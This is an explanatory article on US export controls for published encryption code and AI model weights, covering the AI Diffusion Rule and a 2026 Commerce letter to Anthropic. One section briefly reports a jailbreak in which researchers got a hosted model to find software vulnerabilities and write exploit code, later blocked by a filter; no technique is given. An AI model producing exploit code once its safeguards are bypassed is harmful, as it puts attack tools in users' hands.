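# Published encryption code and open AI model weights under US export controls

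## How did published encryption code come to fall outside US export controls?

The US Export Administration Regulations (EAR) control the export of goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. Encryption software, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it, moved to Commerce Department control under a 1996 presidential order. But a programmer in the United States may post an encryption program's source code on a public website, where anyone in the world can download it, and in most cases need not tell the government.

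In January 2025 BIS made a similar distinction for artificial intelligence. Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns in training, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy of the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, while the developer of a closed-weight model keeps them private. BIS's AI Diffusion Rule added the weights of the most powerful closed-weight models to the control list, as entry 4E091, and left published weights uncontrolled. The encryption exemption dates back to 2000, and BIS has loosened it several times since.

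### The basic terms

An item is "subject to the EAR" when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has jurisdiction over it. Under part 734 of the regulations, *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, that jurisdiction covers everything located in the United States, everything of US origin wherever it is, and certain foreign-made items that contain American content or were made using American technology. An item outside BIS's jurisdiction needs no export licence under the EAR, whatever the destination, although other agencies' rules, such as Treasury sanctions, may still apply. Many items that are subject to the EAR also need no licence, because the requirement depends on what the item is, where it is going and who will use it.

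The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lists the more sensitive items on a control list, where each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Encryption software is in ECCN 5D002. Section 742.15 of the BIS regulations, *Encryption items*, requires a licence to export it to any country except Canada unless a licence exception applies. A licence exception is a standing permission in the regulations that lets exporters who meet its conditions ship without applying for a licence. Most encryption products are exported this way.

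The EAR treat the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Encryption code has a separate definition of export, in section 734.17, which excludes deemed exports. Under that definition, the code must go abroad or to a foreign country's embassy or affiliate in the United States. The Center for Astrophysics' *Export Compliance FAQ* explains that a developer can therefore share encryption source code with a foreign colleague in the same American office without exporting it. But the encryption definition is also broader than the ordinary one in one respect, because it covers posting controlled encryption software on a website accessible from abroad, unless whoever posts it takes adequate precautions against unauthorised transfer. Without an exemption,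 posting encryption code openly would therefore count as an export to every country.

The last term, "published", is defined in section 734.7, which the government posts online in the eCFR under the title *Published*. Unclassified software or technology is published once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". It can be made available through a library open to the public, unlimited distribution at an open conference, or a post on a public website. The test depends only on availability, not on how useful the material might be to a foreign army.

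### How the exemption fits together

Section 734.3(b)(3) of the EAR normally excludes published information and software from the regulations, and section 734.7 defines "published." A developer who posts an ordinary program, such as a spreadsheet, has nothing further to do under the EAR.

BIS withdrew that general freedom for encryption in section 734.7(b), which keeps published encryption software in ECCN 5D002 subject to the EAR. It then restored most of it in section 742.15(b), under which publicly available 5D002 source code is not subject to the EAR, provided the publisher sends any required email notice. Source code is the text that programmers write and can read. Object code, the machine-readable version that a compiler makes from source code, is also exempt if it is publicly available and the matching source code meets the conditions of section 742.15(b).

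Although the drafting is untidy, there is little doubt that encryption source code that meets the conditions is outside the EAR, and so is its object code. Section 742.15(b)(1) states this explicitly, and BIS repeats it in section 734.17. But the only exception in section 734.7(b) is for object code, and a note to section 734.3 still treats encryption source code "in electronic form or media" as subject to the EAR, while a printed book of the same code is not. Someone who read only those two passages would conclude that posting source code online needs a licence. Because the exclusion for encryption source code depends on section 742.15(b) and not on the general rule for published software, BIS could narrow it without changing the treatment of anything else.

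BIS explains why it handles encryption separately in the introduction to section 742.15, which draws on a 1996 presidential order. The government controls encryption software for its "functional capacity to encrypt information", not for any ideas the code may convey to a reader abroad. That distinction between function and expression was at issue in the Bernstein, Junger and Karn lawsuits. BIS also controls some other published software. Section 734.7(c) keeps controls on files posted online that are ready to feed into a 3D printer or machine tool to make a firearm or its frame or receiver, and the regulations have no counterpart to section 742.15(b) for those files.

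### From munition to free download

Encryption software used to be on the US Munitions List, the State Department's list of defence articles. Executive Order 13026, of 15 November 1996, was the basis for moving it to the Commerce Department's control list, under a regime for civilian goods with military uses. The Federal Register's *Encryption Simplification* (2008) quotes the wording that long recorded this transfer in the EAR. Published software usually fell outside that regime, but encryption software stayed under control even when anyone could obtain it.

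The US first significantly loosened its controls on published encryption code on 14 January 2000, when the Bureau of Export Administration, which later became BIS, issued *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000). The rule carried out a policy that the White House had announced the previous September, and the agency wrote that it was, in part, taking account of the "open source" approach to software development. The rule made publicly available encryption source code eligible for License Exception TSU ("technology and software, unrestricted") without government review, as long as the developer charged no royalty on products that others built from the code. The developer had to send the agency the code's internet address, or a copy, by the time of export. Code that did carry a royalty could be exported under a different exception, also without review and with the same kind of notice.

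The 2000 rule left the code subject to the EAR, and the restrictions on countries such as Cuba, Iran and North Korea stayed in force. Open publication was still possible because the agency clarified what counted as knowledge. Many export offences depend on whether the exporter knew where an item was going. The agency stated that posting source code where anyone may download it "would not establish 'knowledge'" of a prohibited export, and would not oblige the developer to investigate who was downloading it. Developers who used the exception did not have to screen downloads either. Knowingly sending the code to those countries was still prohibited.

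In October 2000, a second Bureau of Export Administration rule, *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), extended the same exception to object code compiled from eligible source code, if the object code was free of charge. On 7 January 2011, *Publicly Available Mass Market Encryption Software* (2011), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), removed such object code from the EAR entirely. It also removed published object code for mass-market encryption products, meaning those on general sale to the public. BIS reasoned that no regulation stopped anyone from making such software public, and that once it was public any user anywhere could download it, so ending jurisdiction "will have no effect on export control policy". BIS added that the change would remove any uncertainty exporters still had about whether they were breaking the law.

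That reasoning also applies to source code, which anyone can download just as easily. But BIS stated that it was not decontrolling 5D002 source code. For more than five years, a compiled program could therefore be outside the EAR while the published source code it came from remained subject to the EAR and was exported under a licence exception.

Published encryption source code almost certainly stopped being subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) on 20 September 2016. BIS had still treated it as controlled in 2011, when its export depended on License Exception TSU. *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016), a long Federal Register rule mostly about other items, deleted the exception's source code provision and moved its notice requirement, unchanged, to section 742.15(b). The preamble's explanation is muddled, because BIS described matching object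 code as having been eligible for the exception until then, although it had released that object code in 2011. The effect on source code is clearer in a Bureau of Industry and Security flowchart (2017), which labels it "NOT SUBJECT to the EAR" once the publisher has sent the required email notice.

An item under a licence exception is still subject to the EAR, so the remaining prohibitions still apply when it moves from one country to another. Source code outside the EAR is free of these restrictions. Foreign manufacturers also do not have to count published encryption source code that meets the conditions of section 742.15(b) when they work out whether a product contains enough controlled American content to fall under US rules.

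The most recent loosening came on 29 March 2021, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Administration Regulations* (2021) abolished the email notice for published source code unless the code implements non-standard cryptography, roughly a secret or home-made method of encryption. The agency said this would reduce the burden on exporters while still meeting national security aims, and estimated that it would cut notices about publicly available encryption software by 80%.

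### Who still has to send an email

Many people still believe that every publisher of encryption code must notify the government, partly because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) still publishes outdated guidance. On its page *Encryption items not subject to the EAR*, BIS states that publicly available source code escapes the regulations "once the email notification per section 742.15(b) is sent". A 2017 flowchart that BIS still hosts includes the same general requirement, which was correct until a 2021 rule limited it to non-standard cryptography. Where guidance and regulation differ, the regulation governs. A developer who follows the old guidance loses only the few minutes it takes to send an unnecessary email, but the mistake makes the exemption look more conditional than it is, which matters to anyone who cites encryption as a model for other technologies.

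Section 742.15(b)(2) now requires anyone who publishes 5D002 source code that "provides or performs 'non-standard cryptography'" to notify BIS and the ENC Encryption Request Coordinator by email. The coordinator's mailbox is at the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service. The publisher must send each recipient either the internet address of the source code or a copy of it.

The publisher's choice between these determines when a new notice is due. Someone who sent copies must send new ones "each time the cryptographic functionality of the source code is updated or modified". Someone who sent an internet address has to send a new notice only if the code moves, so the address is the better choice for a project that changes every week. Notices sent before September 2016, under the old licence exception, remain valid.

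Section 742.15(b) does not require the publisher to get approval or wait for a reply. It also sets no deadline for the notice, whereas the 2000 rule required it by the time of export. But the exemption in paragraph (b)(1) is "subject to" the notice requirement, so a publisher who posts the code before sending the notice has controlled software on the internet until the notice is sent. The safe course is to send the email before posting.

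### Does posting a cipher make it "published"?

Part 772 of the EAR, as reproduced in the Linux Foundation's guide *Non-Standard Cryptography*, defines non-standard cryptography as any use of "proprietary or unpublished cryptographic functionality". This includes algorithms that have not been adopted or approved by a recognised international standards body "and have not otherwise been published".

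The closing words leave it unclear whether developers must send the email for a cipher of their own design. Posting the source code reveals the cipher to everyone. If that counts as publishing it, the cipher stops being non-standard once posted, and no email is due. The Linux Foundation leans towards this view. It considers non-standard cryptography rare in open source projects because the code "will be published and therefore will no longer meet the definition".

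This reading would leave section 742.15(b)(2) with almost nothing to cover. Its notice duty applies only to publicly available source code, so if making source code public always took the cipher out of the definition, hardly anyone would owe a notice. Yet BIS kept the duty in 2021 and expected about a fifth of the notices to continue. That is good evidence that the agency did not think making the code public was enough. It is not proof, because some of the remaining notices could concern open code that relies on a separate component whose design its owner keeps secret.

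Other wording from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does not settle the matter. In its technical questionnaire for companies that want an encryption product classified, BIS describes non-standard cryptography as "proprietary, unpublished" functionality. The comma in place of "or" suggests that a cipher must be both, which supports the Linux Foundation's reading. But the same sentence omits the phrase about algorithms that have "otherwise been published", and without it any cipher that lacks a standards body's approval seems to count. A developer with a new cipher can avoid the argument by sending the email, which takes so little effort that there is not much reason to do anything else. The Linux Foundation has sent notices for many of its projects and advises anyone using non-standard cryptography to consult a lawyer.

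### A worked example

Suppose a developer in the United States writes a software library around AES, a cipher that international standards bodies have adopted. While the code is private, emailing it to a collaborator in Berlin is an export that needs a licence or a licence exception, but showing it to a foreign colleague in the same office is not an export. Once the developer posts the source code on a public website with no limits on who may copy it or pass it on, the code is published and uses standard cryptography, so it is outside the EAR. The developer does not have to send a notification email or file a report. The code stays outside the EAR even if the developer charges a royalty on commercial products built from the library. If the developer instead released the code only to approved users who promised not to share it, it would not count as published and would remain subject to the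 EAR.

The developer next writes a library around a cipher they invented, which no standards body has adopted and no paper describes. To be cautious, they email BIS and the coordinator at the National Security Agency before posting, giving the address where the code will appear. The source code is then outside the EAR as soon as it is public. The developer must email again if the project moves to another hosting site, but not if they fix a flaw in the cipher at the same address.

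Now the developer compiles both libraries and posts the results for free download. The compiled AES library is outside the EAR because its source code already is. The compiled home-made cipher is also outside the EAR, provided the developer has sent the notice for its source code. Neither compiled file needs its own notice.

If a developer posts only the compiled files and keeps the source code private, software in ECCN 5D002 remains subject to the EAR even if it is free to download. Published object code in that category is exempt only when its source code also qualifies. A free messaging app could avoid this restriction if its maker classifies it as a mass-market product, or asks BIS to do so. The app would then no longer be subject to the EAR once it was publicly available. In 2021, however, BIS expected most cryptographic libraries to remain outside the mass-market category. A developer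 who withholds a library's source code will therefore probably have to submit the library to BIS for classification and rely on a licence exception.

The exemption is also limited to the published code. If a company builds the AES library into a product it sells abroad, it cannot rely on the library's status. Under Bureau of Industry and Security guidance, a product that incorporates or calls on open source encryption is a new item that the company must assess as a whole.

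## How did the AI Diffusion Rule exempt published model weights, and how did that differ?

BIS exempted published model weights from the AI Diffusion Rule by applying the EAR's general exclusion for published technology, without adding a special provision. For encryption, BIS had withdrawn that exclusion and then restored most of it through section 742.15(b). The AI rule also went further than the encryption rules in one respect, because the publication of one powerful model could exempt other models whose weights stayed private.

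The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the AI Diffusion Rule, formally titled *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, in the Federal Register on 15 January 2025. Most of the rule concerned advanced chips. The controls on model weights were in ECCN 4E091 and a few related provisions. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but BIS told its officials not to enforce the rule, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* reports.

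### What ECCN 4E091 controlled

ECCN 4E091 covered the "parameters", or weights, of any AI model trained with 10²⁶ or more operations. Operations are the calculations in the main training run and in any later training, such as fine-tuning a finished model for a particular purpose. Collecting and curating training data did not count.

According to a technical note, a simple network with N parameters takes about 2N operations to produce an output for each item of training data, and another 4N to work out how the parameters should change. Training on D items therefore takes about 6ND operations. A model with one trillion parameters trained on 17 trillion items would take 6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³ operations, or about 1.02 × 10²⁶, which is just over the threshold.

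If more than 10% of a model's training operations used unpublished data generated by a single AI model, the developer had to add the operations spent generating that data to the total. If the generating model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations used to train that model too. For example, a developer might train a model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of them on unpublished text from an unpublished model that took 8 × 10²⁵ operations to train. The total would exceed 1.3 × 10²⁶, so ECCN 4E091 would cover the new model. If the generating model had been published, the 8 × 10²⁵ operations would not have counted.

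BIS treated the number of operations needed to train a model as a "reasonable proxy" for its performance and said it would consider better measures as they appeared. It set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations because the weights of models below that level were already stored around the world, and foreign developers already offered such models. Government experts expected the next generation of models to make it much easier to threaten US national security. The rule restricted only the weights, so foreign customers could keep using the most powerful American models over the internet without new restrictions.

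### Who could receive controlled weights

Sending controlled weights to any foreign country required a licence, even to Canada, where encryption software can go without one. The deemed export rules also applied, but they exempted permanent regular employees of companies headquartered in the United States or in 18 listed partners, including Canada, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. An American developer could therefore let a Chinese engineer on its permanent staff work with the weights in its US offices.

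Companies headquartered in the listed places could also receive weights without applying for a licence, under a new License Exception AIA (Artificial Intelligence Authorization). They had to keep the weights in a facility that met the rule's security standards and was outside Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, such as China and Russia. The exception depended on where the company was headquartered, so a Japanese company could have used it for a data centre in Brazil, while a Brazilian company would have been ineligible even if its data centre was in Japan.

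Summaries of the licensing policy disagree, largely because BIS explained it inconsistently. BIS wrote in one passage that it would presume denial for "every license application" involving these weights, and in another that it would presume approval for the listed destinations. The binding text, section 742.6(b)(14), presumes denial only where the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered outside the listed places, and it sets no presumption for anyone else. Mondaq's *New Export Control Rule Regulates Global Diffusion of Artificial Intelligence*, a law-firm summary, reports a presumption of denial for all applications. The law firm Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes companies from unlisted countries as unable to hold the weights. That is probably close to how the policy would have worked, but BIS could still have approved a license despite a presumption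 of denial.

Under section 734.9(l), the rule also applied the EAR to foreign-made weights that met the 4E091 description if the developer had trained them on certain advanced chips or computers that were subject to the EAR. BIS had found that many foreign developers of advanced models used chips made directly with US technology. A French company that trained a large private model on such chips would have needed a licence, or a licence exception, to send the weights to another country.

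### Published weights

Note 1 to ECCN 4E091 excluded the weights of any model that had been "published" under section 734.7(a). The note opens with "In accordance with § 734.7", which indicates that BIS was applying the existing rule, not creating a new exemption. BIS had classed weights as "technology", and published technology is outside the EAR unless BIS provides otherwise, so published weights would have been outside the EAR even without the note.

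The exclusion had no upper limit on size and required no notice to the government. It also did not depend on the publisher's nationality or on whether the publisher released the training data or code. A developer with a private model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ operations would have needed a licence to email the weights to one company in Brazil, and BIS would probably have refused it. The same developer could have posted the weights publicly without a licence.

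Weights that were free to download might still not have counted as published if their terms forbade users to pass them on. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 742.15 Encryption items* expressly allows for royalties on products built from encryption code, but ECCN 4E091 had no matching statement about the licence terms of open-weight models.

*The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that the rule might encourage developers to use open release as an "escape hatch". That is plausible for a foreign developer that had trained on American-controlled chips and wanted to share its model across borders, but less so for a company that makes money by keeping its weights private, because publishing them would also give them to competitors.

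### Closed models that open ones had overtaken

Note 2 also excluded some closed-weight models. It compared the number of operations used to train the closed model with the number *needed* to train a model as capable as the most advanced published one, using the most efficient published methods. Capability was to be measured by an aggregate of widely used benchmarks. This test differs from the common summary, which BIS also used, that the note freed any closed model less powerful than the best open one.

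R denotes that number. A private model trained with T operations was controlled only if T was at least 10²⁶ and at least R. R could differ from the number of operations used to train the published model. It would be lower if the developer had trained the model wastefully, and higher if the developer had released the weights but kept an unusually efficient training method secret.

To give exporters certainty, BIS added that R "should not decrease with algorithmic improvements". R could therefore rise when someone published a better model but would not fall when better algorithms reduced the computation needed for training. In January 2025 BIS knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so 10²⁶ was probably still the only threshold that mattered.

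BIS made this exclusion to reduce the economic burden on developers of closed models, and because it reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model when a better one was free to download. The test did not quite match the second reason, because BIS acknowledged elsewhere in the rule that closed developers' secret methods produced more capable models from the same computing power. A closed model trained with slightly fewer than R operations could therefore have been considerably better than the best open model, and worth stealing, yet Note 2 would have excluded it from the controls.

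Developers were not meant to calculate R themselves. They could rely on BIS guidance, or on technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, if any existed. Otherwise, they could ask BIS to classify the model.

### Private models built on open ones

Without a further exclusion, fine-tuning a very large open model could have created a controlled item. The operation count in ECCN 4E091 included earlier training, so a company that downloaded a published model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and adapted it slightly for private use would have had a closed-weight model well above the 10²⁶ threshold.

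Note 1 therefore also excluded models derived from published ones, up to a limit on added training of 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25% of R, whichever was higher. The percentage applied to R, not to the operations used to train the model being adapted, and it was the higher figure only when R exceeded 10²⁶. BIS's introduction to the rule gives the fixed figure as 2 × 10²⁵, but the control-list entry, which is the binding text, gives 2.5 × 10²⁵.

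Published weights were outside the EAR altogether, but private models excluded from ECCN 4E091 were still subject to it. Other EAR restrictions, such as those on prohibited recipients and military uses, could therefore still apply to a closed model excluded by Note 2 or a private fine-tune within the limit.

### A worked example

Suppose that the most advanced published model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train, and that matching it with the best published methods would take the same number. R is then 3 × 10²⁶, and the limit on added training is 25% of that, or 7.5 × 10²⁵ operations.

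A closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations is above the basic threshold but below R, so ECCN 4E091 does not control it. If a company privately fine-tunes the published model with another 5 × 10²⁵ operations, it exceeds the fixed figure of 2.5 × 10²⁵, but the higher limit applies, so the result is not controlled. If the company adds 10²⁶ operations instead, it exceeds the higher limit, and the model's total of 4 × 10²⁶ is also above R, so the weights are controlled for as long as they stay private.

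If another developer then publishes a better model and R rises to 6 × 10²⁶, the limit on added training doubles to 1.5 × 10²⁶. The table includes another closed model, trained with 5 × 10²⁶ operations, to show the wider effect of the change.

| Private model | Before any large open release (R below 10²⁶) | R = 3 × 10²⁶ | R = 6 × 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model, 2 × 10²⁶ operations | Controlled | Not controlled | Not controlled |
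| Closed model, 5 × 10²⁶ operations | Controlled | Controlled | Not controlled |
| Fine-tune of the 3 × 10²⁶ published model, adding 5 × 10²⁵ | Does not exist yet | Not controlled | Not controlled |
| Fine-tune of the same model, adding 10²⁶ | Does not exist yet | Controlled | Not controlled |

Each new open release in the example removes closed models from the control list without any change to the regulations. The release could have come from a company of any nationality, since the definition of "published" does not mention nationality. A Chinese company that posted a strong enough model could have removed American companies' private weights from the list, although the American companies would still have needed official guidance or a BIS classification to rely on the change.

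The definition of R makes a large difference here. Suppose the published model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train, but the best published methods could match it with 1.5 × 10²⁶. R is then 1.5 × 10²⁶, so the closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations is above R and controlled. The limit on added training falls to 3.75 × 10²⁵ operations, so the smaller fine-tune is controlled too.

### Why BIS left published weights free

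BIS wrote that not requiring a licence for open weights was "consistent with its general practice", but most of its explanation was about the models that existed in January 2025. It said the most advanced open-weight models were less powerful than the most advanced closed ones, partly because their developers had used less computing power and partly because developers of closed models had better methods that they kept secret.

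BIS also judged that the economic and social benefits of open weights "currently outweigh the risks". BIS reasoned that small research groups could use them to study whether models were safe and to develop defences against threats such as cyberattacks. Small companies could build products, such as translation applications, that required expertise the leading AI developers lacked. Governments and independent researchers could examine the models' risks directly. BIS noted that only the developer, those who negotiated access, and thieves could take advantage of a model with closed weights.

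BIS qualified its position with the word "currently." It promised to keep monitoring the risks and to consider action if they grew, citing a July 2024 report on open-weight models by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, another Commerce Department agency. But it named no capability, number of operations or date that would trigger a review. If a developer had published a model trained with far more than 10²⁶ operations, its weights would have been exempt from the moment of release, unless BIS had already changed the rules.

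The exclusion for published weights fits awkwardly with BIS's argument for controlling closed weights, which was that a single leak could be irreversible. BIS warned that a terrorist organisation with the weights of an advanced model could gain permanent access to its abilities, and that further copying would be hard to stop. The same would be true of a published model with the same abilities, so BIS's case for treating the two differently depended heavily on open models remaining less capable than closed ones. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that the exclusion confined the controls to a narrow class of models. BIS did want a narrow rule, aimed only at the most advanced models, but the exclusion would have applied even if the most advanced model was open.

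### The two exemptions compared

The table sets the current encryption exemption beside the one in the AI Diffusion Rule.

| | Published encryption code | Published model weights under the AI Diffusion Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Legal route | BIS withdrew the general exclusion for published software, then restored most of it through section 742.15(b) | The general exclusion in section 734.7(a) applied, and Note 1 to ECCN 4E091 confirmed it |
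| What it covers | Source code, and object code if the matching source code qualifies | Any values learned in training, even if the code and data stayed private |
| Notice to government | An email, for non-standard cryptography only | None |
| Derived works kept private | A product that incorporates the code is a new item, which its maker must assess as a whole | Not controlled under ECCN 4E091 if the added training stayed within the limit |
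| Effect on unpublished rivals | None | Could free closed models trained with fewer than R operations |
| How BIS could reverse it | Amend section 742.15(b) | Add an exception for weights to section 734.7 |

The AI Diffusion Rule shows the different legal routes because it also reprinted the control-list entry for encryption software, ECCN 5D002. In a note there, BIS explains that encryption software is "not accorded the same treatment under the EAR as other 'software'" and that it treats encryption software like hardware for licensing purposes. BIS wrote no such note for model weights, although it also controlled them because of what they can do. It argued that hostile users could not run the model without the weights.

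The treatment of unpublished rivals reflects a larger disagreement about foreign availability, the idea that there is little point in controlling something people can get elsewhere. Note 2 is based on that idea, but the government rejected it for encryption in 1996. Executive Order 13026 states that encryption exports could harm national security even where comparable products "are or appear to be available" from foreign sources. President Clinton told Congress that the usual provisions for removing controls on such grounds would not apply, although the Commerce Secretary could still consider foreign availability in particular cases. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria* still excluded the transferred encryption items in May 2026. Publishing an encryption library therefore does not loosen the controls on a competitor's unpublished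 one.

Removing the exemption for published weights would have required one more change than removing the exemption for encryption code. Deleting Note 1 alone would have left published weights outside the EAR under the general rule, so BIS would also have had to write an exception into that rule, like those in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 734.7 Published* for encryption software and certain firearm files. The process could still have been quick, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts such rules from prior public comment, and BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule without it. The fine-tuning limit and the threshold for closed models were even easier to change, since they existed only in the notes to ECCN 4E091.

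## What do export controls say about published model weights now?

Published model weights are outside the EAR today, as they would have been under the AI Diffusion Rule. On 19 November 2026 BIS formally deleted ECCN 4E091, which covered the weights of the most powerful closed models, and did not replace it with a new control on weights. But five months earlier, the Commerce Department had used a letter to a single company to cut off foreign access to two closed-weight models. The dispute over that letter bears on whether the government could stop a developer from publishing weights.

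### How the AI Diffusion Rule ended

On 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to start complying, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would rescind it. In its press release, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), BIS objected that the rule would burden American companies and damage relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to "second-tier status", but did not mention model weights.

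The announcement did not change the text of the regulations. Kirkland's *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Framework* (2025), a law-firm alert, reports that the Commerce Department had "initiated a rescission", with a Federal Register notice to follow. The notice came eighteen months later, and until then ECCN 4E091 stayed on the control list but was not enforced.

The notice was the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency has considered public comments. Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, an article for investors, lists the deletions, which include ECCN 4E091, the definition of "model weights", the provision on foreign-made weights in section 734.9(l), and License Exception AIA. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues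 Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that BIS removed ECCN 4E091. It adds that BIS kept a few parts of the old framework, but the two it names concern chips.

The new controls in the November rule also concern chips. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if they know the centre will supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. They also need a licence to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient is an American company and the exporter files reports. A third set of changes affects chip factories. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and may revise the rule, but the rule's summary contains no proposal to control weights.

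### What remains

The control list no longer includes ECCN 4E091, the entry for model weights. Published weights are still outside the EAR because the general exclusion for published technology never depended on that entry or its notes. A developer can therefore post the weights of a model of any size for anyone to download and pass on, without getting a licence or notifying the government.

Private weights of American origin are still subject to the EAR. In most cases a developer can now send them abroad without a licence because no entry covers them, but may still need one if the destination, recipient or intended use is restricted. The fine-tuning limit and the threshold that compared closed models with open ones were part of the old entry and no longer apply.

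### The June 2026 letter to Anthropic

The American AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Both were hosted models, which customers use over the internet without receiving the weights.

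On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, a notice telling one company that a particular export now needs a licence. These letters take effect immediately, without public rulemaking. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the letter as an order to suspend all access by foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including those Anthropic employs. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

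The government was concerned about a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports both sides' accounts. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that the government had acted only after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and had exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find.

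The controls lasted 18 days. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again from 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change on X, as Fortune (2026) reported. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It also promised the government expanded pre-release access to future models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security.

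### The legal basis for the letter

Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies two authorities that Commerce cited. The first, section 744.22 of the EAR, restricts exports for military-intelligence purposes in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. Commerce nevertheless applied the letter to foreigners of every nationality and did not explain which military-intelligence uses it had in mind. The second, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), is part of the Export Control Reform Act and allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

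BIS had sent "is informed" letters before, mostly to stop chip companies from supplying particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of the Anthropic letter unprecedented.

Commerce does not appear to have relied on ECCN 4E091, although the entry was still formally on the control list. Commentators generally assumed that the entry had already been removed. Rozenshtein writes that President Trump rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule as soon as he returned to office, and the Harvard Law Review essay dates the rescission to May 2025. Using the entry would have meant enforcing a rule that BIS had publicly promised not to enforce. It would also have restricted only transfers of the weights, which Anthropic's customers never received.

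### Is using a hosted model an export?

BIS's past statements suggest that letting foreigners use a model remotely, without giving them its weights, is not an export. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces the agency's position to an advisory opinion of January 2009, which concluded that providing computing capacity over the internet is not subject to the EAR. BIS reaffirmed that view in 2014. In other opinions, it found no export when a company let foreigners use software on an American server, so long as they could not download the software and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

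It is no easier to argue that foreigners inside the United States receive an export. Such a "deemed export" requires a "release" of technology or source code. The Harvard Law Review essay accepts that handing over weights would probably be a release, but someone who types a question into Fable 5 sees only the answer. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology is not by itself a release.

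Commerce could reply that users can extract a model's abilities without seeing its weights. In "distillation", a developer sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains a rival model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of doing this. But a skilled programmer can also laboriously reconstruct source code from object code, and the EAR still do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export.

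Rozenshtein also raises the possibility that a model's answer might be controlled technology, which the EAR define as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. An answer that explained how to build a restricted cyberattack tool might qualify, for example. That theory could support a control on particular answers, but it is a weak basis for the June letter, which named the models and did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help someone make.

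In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. Rozenshtein reads the bill as a sign that existing law did not clearly cover such use. The November 2026 rule did not settle the question. It requires licences for chips that go to certain data centres but does not classify using a hosted model as an export. Wiley nevertheless considers that the rule materially narrows BIS's earlier position on remote computing.

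Legion Legaltech challenged the letter in the federal district court in Washington on 23 June, in *Legion Legaltech, Corp. v. United States*. It argued that using a model through the cloud is not a release of technology, and that the models and their answers are "informational materials". Congress has protected such materials from some economic sanctions, but under a different statute from the one that authorizes the EAR. The government lifted the controls a week after the company sued, which may have left the court with nothing to decide. The case's current status is unclear.

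### Downloadable models stayed free

On 13 June, the day after Anthropic switched off its models, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with downloadable weights and a permissive licence. A business in Berlin that had just lost Fable 5 could run GLM-5.2 on its own computers without American permission. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) presents the release as a response to the letter. Z.ai cannot have trained a model overnight, so the letter could have affected only the timing and the marketing. The paper is more persuasive when it argues that cutting off American models encourages foreign customers to adopt open Chinese ones. It reports on usage at OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models. Chinese open-weight models made up under 2% of OpenRouter's traffic in late 2024 and about 61% of usage among its top models in 2026.

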